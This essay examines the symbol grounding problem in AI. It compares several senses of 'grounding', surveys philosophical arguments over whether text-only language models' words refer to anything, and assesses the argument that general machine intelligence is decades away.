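# Is AI research making progress on grounding, and is general machine intelligence decades away?

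## What grounding means, and the claim that nobody is working on it

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, grounding is the connection between a system's words or internal states and the things in the world they are about. A person who uses the word "cat" can usually pick out a cat, stroke one, and notice when somebody has mistaken a fox for one. A computer program can use "cat" correctly in text while connecting the word only to other words. Philosophers and psychologists argued about that difference long before chatbots existed, and it became a practical matter once companies began building general-purpose AI systems from programs that learn from text.

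People often argue that real machine intelligence needs grounding, that no current research addresses grounding, and that real machine intelligence is therefore decades away. Checking this argument requires first settling what "grounding" means, because researchers use the word for at least six different things.

### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about a theory that had prevailed for several decades, which held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. On this theory, the mind combines symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, not on what they stand for. A computer program works this way. People can read meaning into its output, as they do with a book, but that meaning is in the readers' heads. Harnad asked how the meaning could ever belong to the system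 itself.

The philosopher John Searle had made a similar argument ten years earlier. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines answering Chinese messages by following a program's rules by hand. He matches shapes and returns replies that no one could distinguish from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

Harnad's own example has two versions. In the first, you have to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, so every string of characters you look up leads only to more strings of characters. This is very hard, though perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes in a similar way by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. In the second, you have to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary,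 with no other language to translate into and no experience to match the entries against. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and he adds in a footnote that replacing the dictionary with all of Chinese literature, along with everything else that can be put into symbols, would make it no easier. The way chatbots are now trained, on large collections of text, resembles what the footnote describes.

His solution starts with the senses. Seeing horses leaves a person with internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, which are enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise something *as* a horse, the person also needs a filtered version that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The name "horse" attaches to this filtered version. Once some names are grounded this way, they can be used to describe and so ground other words. Someone who has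 learned to identify horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could in principle recognise a zebra at first sight.

Harnad rejects the idea of building the symbol system first and connecting it to the world later, for example by adding a camera. He argues that connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" is nearly the whole problem of cognition, so this approach leaves almost all of that problem unsolved.

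The grounding problem arises only for words that refer to something, so it excludes words such as "if", which have uses but don't refer to anything. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, estimates that words that do refer make up 95% or more of the vocabulary. He considers consciousness, or whether it feels like anything to mean what one says, a further and harder question that grounding alone would not answer.

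### How language models brought the problem back

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words that the model encodes as long lists of numbers. The model predicts each piece from the ones before it. Each time, the training program compares the prediction with the piece that came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make that piece more likely.

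Nothing in that procedure involves a horse. A text-only model, trained without images, sound or robot data, takes in text and is scored against text, much like the learner with the dictionary. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers, so the model places "horse" near "mule", and the arrangement reflects how people use the words.

Harnad aimed his argument at symbol-manipulating programs with hand-written rules. He thought neural networks, the technology behind language models, were exempt from the problem so long as they did not try to be symbol systems, and he proposed them as the part of the mind that learns what horses look like. But he had in mind networks that receive sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a network that receives only text seems to have the same problem, with numbers in place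 of symbols. They also argue, using a theory of reference from philosophy, that some language models can overcome it.

### Six uses of one word

Coelho Mollo and Millière complain that researchers conflate different notions of grounding, and they separate five.

*Referential* grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both refer to the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this to be the sense of grounding that matters for Harnad's question, since he asked how symbols come to be about anything.

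*Sensorimotor* grounding ties a word to perception and bodily action. Someone who knows the word "football" from playing links it to the movement of a kick, the look of the pitch and the sound of the ball. Harnad's solution is of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding links one internal representation to another and so leaves open how either connects to the world.

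*Relational* grounding ties a word's meaning to other words. For example, learning that bachelors are unmarried males fixes part of the meaning of "bachelor" through "unmarried" and "male". Text-only models have a great deal of this grounding because their training consists of learning how words go together.

*Communicative* grounding is the process by which speakers make sure that a listener has understood them. For example, one friend says "meet me at the bank", the other asks "the river or the money?", and after the answer both know they mean the same place. The term comes from research on this process, and researchers who build dialogue systems have adopted it.

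*Epistemic* grounding ties statements to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a base of rules and facts about infectious blood diseases before suggesting a diagnosis. The modern equivalent is a chatbot that retrieves documents and checks its answer against them.

Engineers who work with images use the term more narrowly still. *Visual grounding* means finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) gives the example of a photograph and the phrase "Book with three teddy bears on the cover", where the model has to return the region containing that book. The paper also applies the term to questions ("which of these objects is used to cut items?") and to instructions for software that operates a web page, where the model has to find the right button before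 pressing it.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot is a text-only model that looks up the hospital's treatment guidelines before it answers. It is grounded in the epistemic sense, because its answers are based on documents that a doctor can check. It is not grounded in the sensorimotor sense, because it has never seen a rash or felt a fever. Philosophers dispute whether it is grounded in the referential sense.

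Researchers mix these senses in print. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), language models learn from text without a body or contact with the world, and this lack of grounding can lead them to state plausible falsehoods. This links a sensorimotor lack to an epistemic failure, though the chatbot with the guidelines might avoid many such falsehoods without acquiring a body. The first may cause the second, but somebody has to show it. Visual grounding is a small example of why evidence is needed. Some researchers had suggested that training a model to commit to specific locations in an image would make its descriptions more accurate. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report that later studies, using image captioning and question answering, found no causal link between such training and models inventing fewer objects. That result covers one kind of training and one kind of error, and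 it settles nothing about bodies, but it shows that progress in one sense of grounding need not carry over to another.

### The argument, step by step

The claim that general intelligence is decades away because of grounding has four premises and a conclusion.

1. General intelligence needs grounding.
2. Current systems lack grounding.
3. No current research addresses grounding.
4. A problem that nobody works on takes decades to solve.

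Therefore general intelligence is decades away.

The parts of this argument often appear separately. The Conversation's *Why your cat is lousy at chess* (2019) comes close to the first half, saying that connecting digital symbols to the real world "remains completely unresolved" and that there will be no general AI without a solution. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* gives the conclusion. Responding to a DeepMind executive's boast that "the game is over", it says that AI that can grasp the true meaning of articles and videos is "likely decades away".

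The argument works only if "grounding" means the same thing throughout. If general intelligence needs referential grounding and current systems lack sensorimotor grounding, it doesn't follow that they lack what general intelligence needs.

### Does general intelligence need grounding?

This depends on what general intelligence is, and people define it differently. The plainest definition is the ability to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The Scientific American article has the flexibility and resourcefulness of human intelligence. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer asks for a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems "like a human does", and as competently. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

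Whether general intelligence requires grounding depends partly on how it is defined. If the test is a range of intellectual tasks, the question is empirical and can be answered by looking at what ungrounded systems can do. If the system has to think *like a human*, the definition may already include grounding, since humans learn about the world through their senses. If the tasks include nursing and plumbing, the system needs some sensorimotor connection to the world almost by definition, whatever one thinks about how words get their meaning.

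Ma and Narayanan (2026) make the most explicit case for the premise in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having four properties and discuss each in turn.

- Motivation needs grounding, because an agent that pursues a goal must rank some states of affairs above others, and symbols by themselves come with no ranking.
- Prediction does not. Language models predict human text extremely well from its statistics alone.
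- An understanding of cause and effect needs an environment with consistent rules in which the agent can act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience needs the ranking again, so that the agent can tell an improvement from a setback.

Three of the four therefore need grounding, and they argue that none needs a body. Their example is a language-model agent on the internet, with files for memory, the ability to write its own tools and one cooperative human to help it past the checks that keep bots out. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes, see which line of work pays best and do more of that.

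Ma and Narayanan concede that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and their argument depends on how good the list of four is. They also use "grounding" broadly, so that human ratings of a model's answers and feedback from its software tools both provide it. Anyone who borrows their case for the first premise also adopts this broad sense, in which some language models already have some grounding, and that makes the second premise harder to defend.

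Support also comes from research on world models, which predict how a scene or environment will change, often given an action. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) gives the example of the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To act on it, a system needs to know how the physical and social world behaves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think more research on world models is needed for language models to reach a high level of general intelligence.

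In 1990 Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for people who model the mind. If a symbol system does everything its builders want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it. He thought grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. A participant in *Has the symbol grounding problem just gone away*, a forum discussion prompted by the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote that the problem remains but that people were wrong about which tasks required solving it first.

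Both theoretical arguments about what intelligence and meaning are and evidence of how well systems perform bear on this premise. If a system that lacks grounding in the relevant sense does a task well, the premise fails for that task, though it may still hold for others.

### Do current systems lack it?

Hardly anyone disputes that text-only models lack sensorimotor grounding. In *Language Writ Large*, much of which is a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad holds that ChatGPT has no direct sensorimotor grounding and does not understand what it produces. He also admits that nobody understands how it does so well without either. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes errors in basic physical reasoning to the same lack of grounding.

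The phrase "current systems" needs as much care as "grounding", because it has covered different kinds of program. The Conversation's 2019 essay is about programs that label photographs, which the writer points out have no knowledge of a cat's purr or the feel of its fur. Harnad was discussing a chatbot in 2024. Since then developers have trained models on video and built others that output robot movements, and what was true of a photo-labelling program may not be true of those.

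Different senses of grounding also call for different evidence. Whether a model's words refer to anything is largely a question for philosophical theory, though studies of the network's internals can help. Sensorimotor grounding is easier to measure. Researchers can compare a model's ratings of words with average human ratings, for example of how strongly people experience a thing by touch. They can train two similar models, only one of them with images or sound, and look for a difference. They can also test whether a video model predicts that a dropped ball will fall, or whether a robot picks up the right cup.

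### Is nobody working on it?

The third premise comes in two strengths, and people who defend the argument tend to move from one to the other when pressed.

The strong form of the claim is that nobody works on grounding. Because this is a claim about what researchers do, it can be tested against published papers, laboratories' programmes and products that depend on the results. One serious programme would refute it, provided that the programme addresses the sense of grounding the claim is about. Work on visual grounding, for example, counts against the claim if the speaker meant the link between phrases and things in pictures. If the speaker meant intrinsic meaning in Harnad's sense, they can reasonably question whether drawing a box around a teddy bear in a picture is relevant.

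The weak form of the claim is that work on grounding exists but has got nowhere. The Effective Altruism Forum post takes a version of this view. It lists six unsolved problems (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability) and claims that language models "have made no progress on any of these". Grounding is not on the list by name, though learning from video comes close. Testing the weak form requires evidence of results over time, ideally scores on the same test in successive years. The weak form is also harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that an improvement was not the kind that counts. Saying in advance what would count avoids this problem.

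Some complaints that sound like the third premise are milder than either form of it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes research as "still sparse", but only research on how language models fail at physical reasoning, which is a small part of the subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls for stronger work on world models, which implies that some work already exists.

### Does an unsolved problem take decades?

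The fourth premise, about the speed of research, has to match the third. If the third premise is that nobody works on grounding, the fourth should be about how long neglected problems usually take to solve. If the third is that people work on grounding and fail, the fourth should be about how much longer such problems usually remain unsolved, and the history of science may well support a different estimate.

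*The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models and people give meaning to abstract concepts, suggests that real progress may require fundamental changes, such as new training techniques or different network designs. That is some reason to expect a long wait, though a new training technique can also arrive quickly. The writer who opened the forum discussion about GPT-4 had instead expected grounding to come as a side effect of general improvements, without anyone working on it specifically, and thought GPT-4 had largely confirmed this. Even so, the writer found its physical intuition weak, and someone who replied called what grounding it had unreliable and fragile.

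Even if the six problems are unsolved, that does not show that general intelligence is decades away. The Effective Altruism Forum writer holds that general intelligence is as far away as the solutions to those problems, and that their timing is hard to predict, as progress in basic science generally is. If so, the distance is unknown. Estimating it in years requires evidence about how long comparable problems took to solve, how earlier predictions about AI turned out, and what forecasters with a track record expect now.

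General machine intelligence could also be decades away even if the argument for that conclusion fails. The Conversation's writer calls grounding necessary but probably not sufficient for general AI, and the other problems on the forum list might take decades on their own. Showing that research on grounding is going well would remove only one reason to expect a long wait.

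## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

The dispute over whether a text-only model's words refer to anything has mostly been about theory, because two people can agree on everything the model does and still disagree about reference. The best-known argument that the words don't refer is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

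### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, alone on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at noticing which signals follow which. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B. The octopus stands for a language model, and the argument behind the story has three premises.

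1. Meaning links linguistic form, the visible or audible side of language, to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A text-only model trains on form alone.
3. A learner cannot work out the link from form alone.

If all three hold, a text-only model cannot learn meaning. Bender and Koller also used the argument to predict what would happen if a bear attacked A and she begged for advice on fighting it off with a couple of sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" to a stick, so it would have no useful advice, and A would discover the deception.

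The weakest part of Bender and Koller's argument is the prediction that the octopus would fail to help A. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, reports Sahlgren and Carlsson's reply that most people would also be useless to someone fighting a bear, and nobody concludes that most people don't understand English. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who are world experts at repelling bears with sticks and telegraph each other about nothing else. An octopus that had also listened to them could give A good advice without ever having encountered a stick. On this view, the original octopus failed because of the topics it had overheard. Language models have since supported this view to some extent, since they often give plausible answers to the kind of practical requests that Bender and Koller expected them to fail at.

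Without the prediction, the argument is harder to test, and anyone who wants to reject its conclusion has to reject a premise. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. They think the worry survives, because the octopus's messages would still seem to mean something only to A and B.

### Recovering meaning from form

The third premise is a claim about learning, and Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) formalized a version of it in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Bender and Koller required the learner to discover what an expression stands for, but here it only has to build representations that match exactly when two expressions have the same value, as "2+2" and "4" do.

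The learner's evidence consists of assertions, which here means statements that two expressions have the same value within a particular surrounding text. Programmers write assertions to check their code, as in "assert 2+2 == 4". In the formal setting, the learner may pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and an all-knowing oracle tells it whether the values are equal.

In a *strongly transparent* language, such as simple arithmetic, every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner can always succeed on these languages. For each expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one is equal to the original, and keeps the first that is. "2+2" and "1+3" both lead to "4", so they get the same representation. The search always ends because, if nothing earlier matches, it reaches the original expression, which is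 equal to itself.

In other languages, the value of an expression can change with its surroundings, as the value of "x" in a program depends on an earlier line that sets x. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of such languages no procedure can succeed. For example, suppose programs may contain the test "n < M". The surrounding text sets n, while M is a fixed part of the language, may be infinite, and is never shown. If M is infinite, "n < M" can be replaced by "true" anywhere. If M is 1,000,001, the two expressions differ, but only in programs where n is greater than a million. The learner can ask only a finite number of questions before it must answer. M might be finite but larger than every n it tried, so there is always some language in the class that the learner gets wrong.

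Everyday language is closer to this case than to arithmetic, since what "here" or "she" refers to depends on the conversation. But I would be careful about applying the proof to language models. It requires a learner to succeed exactly on every language in a class, and a person who could only watch the programs run would fail for the same reason. Success in the transparent case wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller either, because a learner can find out that "2+2" and "4" match without any concept of four things.

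Text does better under a looser standard that accepts strong evidence without proof. People who live in the world wrote the text, so its patterns are evidence about the world. A complete encyclopaedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, would be close to useless alone. With a short passage in both Linear A and English as a key, it would become a description of the whole world. Some key might also give a sensible reading to a random string of the same length, but that key would have to contain all the information itself. A short key works for the encyclopaedia because the patterns of its words already contain its author's knowledge of the world.

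The pattern of words in a text can even help show what some of them mean. Suppose you are translating an unknown language and have narrowed "gavagai" (a word the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made up for a puzzle about translation) down to either "rabbit" or "cooked meal". You think another word, "snark", means "fur". If "snark" nearly always appears when the text is about a gavagai, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". If it almost never does, "gavagai" probably means "cooked meal", since cooked meals rarely have fur.

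Suppose an unfamiliar word is equally likely to mean "rabbit" or "meal", and you expect a mention of fur in 90% of passages about rabbits and 5% of passages about meals. One passage containing both the unfamiliar word and "fur" moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favour of "rabbit", because 90 is 18 times 5. A second, independent passage containing both moves them to 324 to 1, even though you never saw anyone point at a rabbit.

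The weakness here is that you already knew about rabbits, meals and fur. You are like Harnad's second-language learner with the Chinese dictionary. The octopus can learn that "gavagai" and "snark" go together, but "rabbit" and "meal" are only more words to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of words could be internally consistent, so something other than consistency has to pick out the one that fits our world.

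Experiments can partly answer how much that something has to supply. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how to mix a colour. The model then had to produce codes for colour names it had not seen paired with one. It did well, which suggests that the colour words inside the model were already arranged in nearly the same way as the colours. In a second task, the researchers drew small grids out of text characters and showed the model a few examples of words such as "left" and "up". GPT-3, unlike smaller models, extended the scheme to related words, and even to grids that the researchers had rotated.

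This looks much like the short key to the encyclopaedia. A sceptic can object that an RGB code is itself text, so the model only went from text to text. But whether the code for "cyan" is right depends on what cyan looks like, and the model got many such codes right after very little help.

### A causal link and a history

In their own account, Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain what a text-only model needs besides a consistent network of words. They first circulated it in April 2023, and a peer-reviewed version came out in February 2026. It draws on teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories on which a state is about something partly because of what the state is for. The account sets two conditions for referential grounding.

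The state must carry information about the thing through some causal connection. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Text also carries information about the world, but through a longer causal chain. People who write about rain have been rained on, or have learned about rain from others who have, so patterns in their writing reflect facts about rain. A model that learns these patterns picks up some of those facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think the length of the chain is a problem. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and other people's testimony.

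Carrying information isn't enough for meaning. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't *mean* fire, because a representation can be mistaken and smoke can't. So the second condition is a history that gives the state the function of carrying the information. For example, certain nerve cells in the brain's visual area respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did. When one of them fires and there is no edge, that is an error, because its function is to detect edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning can also give a state a function.

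They find the clearest case of such a history late in a chatbot's training, in *preference tuning*. Human raters compare a model's answers, and the training program adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters mark down falsehoods, the adjustments strengthen internal patterns that help the model give true answers by carrying information about how things are. On this theory, carrying that information then becomes the patterns' function. The model doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. When it invents a court case, a pattern has failed, but this counts as a failure only because the pattern has a function.

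Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between meaning and no meaning, since it isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he confuses how good a system's output is with whether its internal states are about anything. The two vary independently, and many simple animals have meaningful internal states but produce nothing impressive. I think the reply works, but it has a drawback that I return to below.

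They are more tentative about the earlier and much longer stage, in which the model only predicts the next piece of text. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model needs far less capacity to keep track of the situation than to memorise all the descriptions. Training would therefore favour internal states that track the situation.

The evidence comes mainly from board games. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move using only written records of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found patterns inside the network that encode whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. When they altered the pattern for one square to mark it as the player's instead of the opponent's, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered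 board, so the network had a record of the board and used it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that prediction alone may yield reference in limited domains, but they don't claim that this carries over to language in general. Othello, unlike most writing, has fixed rules and only a handful of kinds of thing to keep track of. The list of moves also determines the whole position, so the text contains everything there is to know about the board, whereas a conversation about rabbits leaves out nearly everything about the rabbits.

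Neither condition mentions eyes or hands, so they hold that reference requires neither images nor a body. To show that these aren't sufficient either, they imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Scientists fit millions of people with it and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as possible, but it would be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text, and its contact with the world would be no more direct. It would represent far more of the world's structure, which they treat as a difference of degree.

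CLIP is a model that learned to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its internal states acquired the function of tracking the things in the photographs. They have similar doubts about a language model that sends commands to a robot through a separate controller, because the robot's actions in the world don't change anything in the language model.

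In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on a combination of camera images, the robot's sense of its own position and the actions it takes. This training keeps some internal states because they help an action succeed. A body can therefore contribute to reference if it is part of the learning.

### Contact through other people

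In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters and that both the causal chain and the selection are real, but asks what the training selects *for*. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but Cojocariu responds to later versions of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument and cites work from February 2026.)

Cojocariu compares a language model to a frog that snaps at flies. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so over many generations the world itself weeds out bad detectors, and the frog that makes the mistake is the one that starves. A language model differs on both counts. Next-word prediction keeps whatever models text well, and preference tuning keeps whatever human raters approve of. The raters have encountered dogs and fires, but the model receives only a number from them rating a piece of text. Cojocariu writes that the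 selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly is taken away, but a model's internal state for "fire" would not change if every fire on Earth were put out. He illustrates this with an Earth-trained model sent to Mars with a group of settlers. Their language soon shifts, so that "outside" comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum and "heavy" adjusts to gravity of 0.38 g. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

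The Mars case shows that a text-only model can't detect a change by itself, but I don't think it shows that the model's words refer to nothing. An old street map still refers to the city after the council has moved the streets, because it can only be wrong about the city if it refers to it. The argument about raters is stronger. If most raters believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, preference tuning will reward the model for saying so. Cases like this favour the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning turns a model's internal states towards human beliefs, and that before fine-tuning those states represent only which words occur together.

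A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that frogs also snap at pellets, but their detector is still for catching flies, because flies fed their ancestors. Raters' approval may likewise be a fallible stand-in for truth. Whether training selects for approval or for truth depends on how one defines what a process selects for, a question philosophers already found hard in the case of frogs.

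Cojocariu has a more demanding notion of grounding, as something an organism achieves by living through encounters it cares about, before it has any words. A child, for example, knows cats from chasing and stroking them before learning the word "cat". This notion rules out language models almost by definition. It also makes experience part of the grounding problem, whereas Harnad had kept it out.

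A more formal version of the idea that models borrow comes from Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by the mappings between their parts, to compare a person who consults reliable sources with a person who asks a language model. Write h for the person's situation, meaning what they know and what they want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from the sources. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer. The model succeeds when

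P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which says that every claim in the answer is one the sources would support. Any claim outside that set is a hallucination. By this definition an unsupported claim that happens to be true still counts as a hallucination, and a falsehood that the sources share does not.

The formula also shows one problem with having only text. Suppose an angler and a saver both type "Is the bank safe?" Their situations differ, but the model receives the same words from both. To be sure of succeeding in either case, it can assert only what is in both sets, which here is probably very little.

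In the accompanying diagram, an arrow representing experience runs directly from the person to the world, and the model has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. The definition of success doesn't include the arrow, so the mathematics supports their account of hallucination but not their claim about grounding, which has to rest on the same kind of philosophical argument as everyone else's.

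Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees that language models lack grounding but objects to the word "circumvent" and says the models are cheating. Alan Turing's test requires a machine to converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person, and Harnad thinks Turing would have dismissed a machine that did this with a "superhuman database of crib notes".

In his comment, he describes more exactly what the models are missing. *Direct* grounding means learning a category by trial and error, with correction. For example, a forager who gets sick from eating the wrong mushrooms learns which features to look for. *Indirect* grounding means learning a category from a description in words one has already grounded, such as learning what a zebra is from "a horse with stripes". Studies of dictionaries suggest that people need to ground only a small number of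 words directly, perhaps as few as 1,000, and can learn the rest from definitions.

Harnad argues that the words of a definition have to be grounded for the learner but not for the teacher. A chatbot can therefore teach you what a zebra is without having grounded any words of its own. It could not learn the same thing from you, because it lacks the first thousand grounded words and has no means of getting them. Harnad says that to get them, it would need to be a robot that can act on the things its words refer to about as well as a person can.

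The forager example also holds up better than Harnad's original sensory images against Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection that such images are only more internal representations, because the mushroom itself corrects the forager. Both sides thus want the world to correct the system's states, but they disagree about whether correction still counts when it comes through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it does, and give quarks as an example. Harnad can answer that people who learn about quarks from books already have their thousand grounded words. I know of no fact about language models that would settle this, because both sides accept the same description of how the models work.

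### Whether the problem applies at all

Another way to answer the argument is to reject its first premise, that meaning is a link between words and things. Gubelmann does this and regards the grounding problem for language models as a leftover from a particular theory of mind.

In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of the theory Harnad was attacking, people think in an unconscious inner code, a "language of thought". Nobody is taught this code, so it is fair to ask how its symbols got their meaning. Gubelmann argues that English, by contrast, is a social practice, and its words mean what they do because speakers hold one another to norms of correct use. On this view, asking what connects "stick" to sticks besides those norms assumes a bad theory of meaning. The grounding problem would apply to a language model only if the model also used such an inner code, and Gubelmann thinks it irrational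 to suppose that it does.

He tells two grounding problems apart by asking whether the problem would go away if theorists thought about it differently. If a robot keeps picking up the wrong cup, a change of theory won't help, and the problem is one for engineers. If the system already does everything asked of it and somebody still feels that something is missing, the problem is philosophical and might go away with a change of theory.

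Others reach similar conclusions from less drastic premises. In Gubelmann's survey, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that a word can have meaning without reference, through the role its concept plays in relation to other concepts. They think the models' performance is good evidence that the models learn such roles. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the words a model produces do refer, because they inherit reference from the history of the texts the model trained on, much as a person can refer to someone they have only heard mentioned.

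I find Gubelmann's argument that competent use of words needs no hidden link behind it convincing, but it removes less of the problem than it seems to. Norms of use govern actions as well as talk. Somebody who responds to "pass me the stick" with a fluent paragraph instead of passing the stick has not followed the norm for that request. If meaning is correct use, a system that can only write has mastered only the written part of the practice. Gubelmann would call the rest an engineering problem, and it is the part that matters for what machines can do.

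### What a verdict on reference predicts

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, two networks can have the same abilities even if only one of them refers to anything. They imagine an untrained network whose random settings happen to be identical to those of a finished chatbot. The two would answer every question the same way. On their theory, though, only the chatbot's states refer to things in the world, because the untrained network has no history. The theory therefore wouldn't help someone decide which of the two to consult about a rash.

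The sceptics reach much the same conclusion from the opposite position. Harnad accepts that an ungrounded model can pass a purely verbal test by cheating. According to Cojocariu, no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that language models' states are not directed at the world, but that a system can be competent at tasks concerning the world without such states.

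If reference doesn't predict ability, we can ask why it matters. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what Coelho Mollo and Millière gain by proving referential grounding if it isn't evidence that the model understands language. They say that grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. Their reply to Grindrod commits them to this concession. A commenter on their 2026 summary asked how a tuned language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since a person also adjusts a controller's settings until it guides a machine successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller refers, in a minimal way, to the temperature it regulates. But then reference is a very modest achievement, and we learn little about a chatbot's intelligence by granting that it refers.

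Some arguments that a lack of grounding limits a model's ability need an extra premise. In one, a model trained to predict human writing does well by modelling how people write and gains nothing from modelling the underlying physics, so it should level off at about human ability. One proposed test is to give a model every physics paper up to 1904 and see whether it arrives at relativity. The argument could be right, but it depends on a claim about what training rewards. It would hold equally if every word in the model referred perfectly, and it would stop applying once developers rewarded a model for something other than imitation, such as writing a program that runs.

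Sensorimotor grounding is a better candidate for a limit on ability, because it concerns information. A system that has never received data about how a wet glass slips in the hand may well handle glasses badly. Researchers can measure whether it does, and whether text contains enough about wet glasses to make up for the gap. Anyone who says that text-only models will fail for lack of grounding therefore has to name the task and the information that the text leaves out.

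## What progress on grounding would look like in practice

Naming the task is not enough, because a system can often do a task without the ability the tester had in mind. A patient with poor eyesight can recite the bottom line of an optician's chart from memory, and a model that has read about an event can predict it without knowing anything else about the things involved.

Some senses of grounding are fairly easy to measure. Researchers can test epistemic grounding by checking whether the document a chatbot retrieved supports each statement in its answer. They can test communicative grounding by saying "meet me at the bank" and seeing whether the system asks which bank. A standard score for visual grounding is the area shared by the model's region and the correct region, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0.

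Sensorimotor and referential grounding are harder to test. Deciding whether a system's words refer to things may not help predict its behaviour, but a tester can still check whether its descriptions of things stay accurate when the things change, and whether it can act on those things.

### T2 and T3

Alan Turing's test covers only conversation. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, objected that people also recognise, handle and describe the things they talk about, and he proposed a version that includes all of this. He later called Turing's version T2, the "pen-pal" test, and his own T3. To pass T3, a robot must converse and deal with objects, people and events in a way that nobody can tell from a person's. Two higher levels also require the candidate's internal workings to match a person's, which Harnad thinks is too much to require. He calls a system a toy if it reproduces only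 a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess.

Harnad (2001) insists in *Minds, Machines and Turing* that a candidate for T2 must be able to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, and he calls fooling 70% of people once scientifically meaningless. Jones and Bergen (2025) later reported almost exactly that in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. After talking for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, participants picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a 15-minute version in which the two best models still passed, but by a smaller margin.

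In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about the world's objects "till doomsday" on nothing but hearsay. Language models now converse well enough on hearsay that short conversations no longer separate grounded systems from ungrounded ones. Harnad also argued for a body on the grounds that you could enclose a photo in a letter to your pen-pal and ask about the blue object in it, which would defeat a computer without senses. Multimodal models now accept the photo, so the tester also has to check whether it affected the answer.

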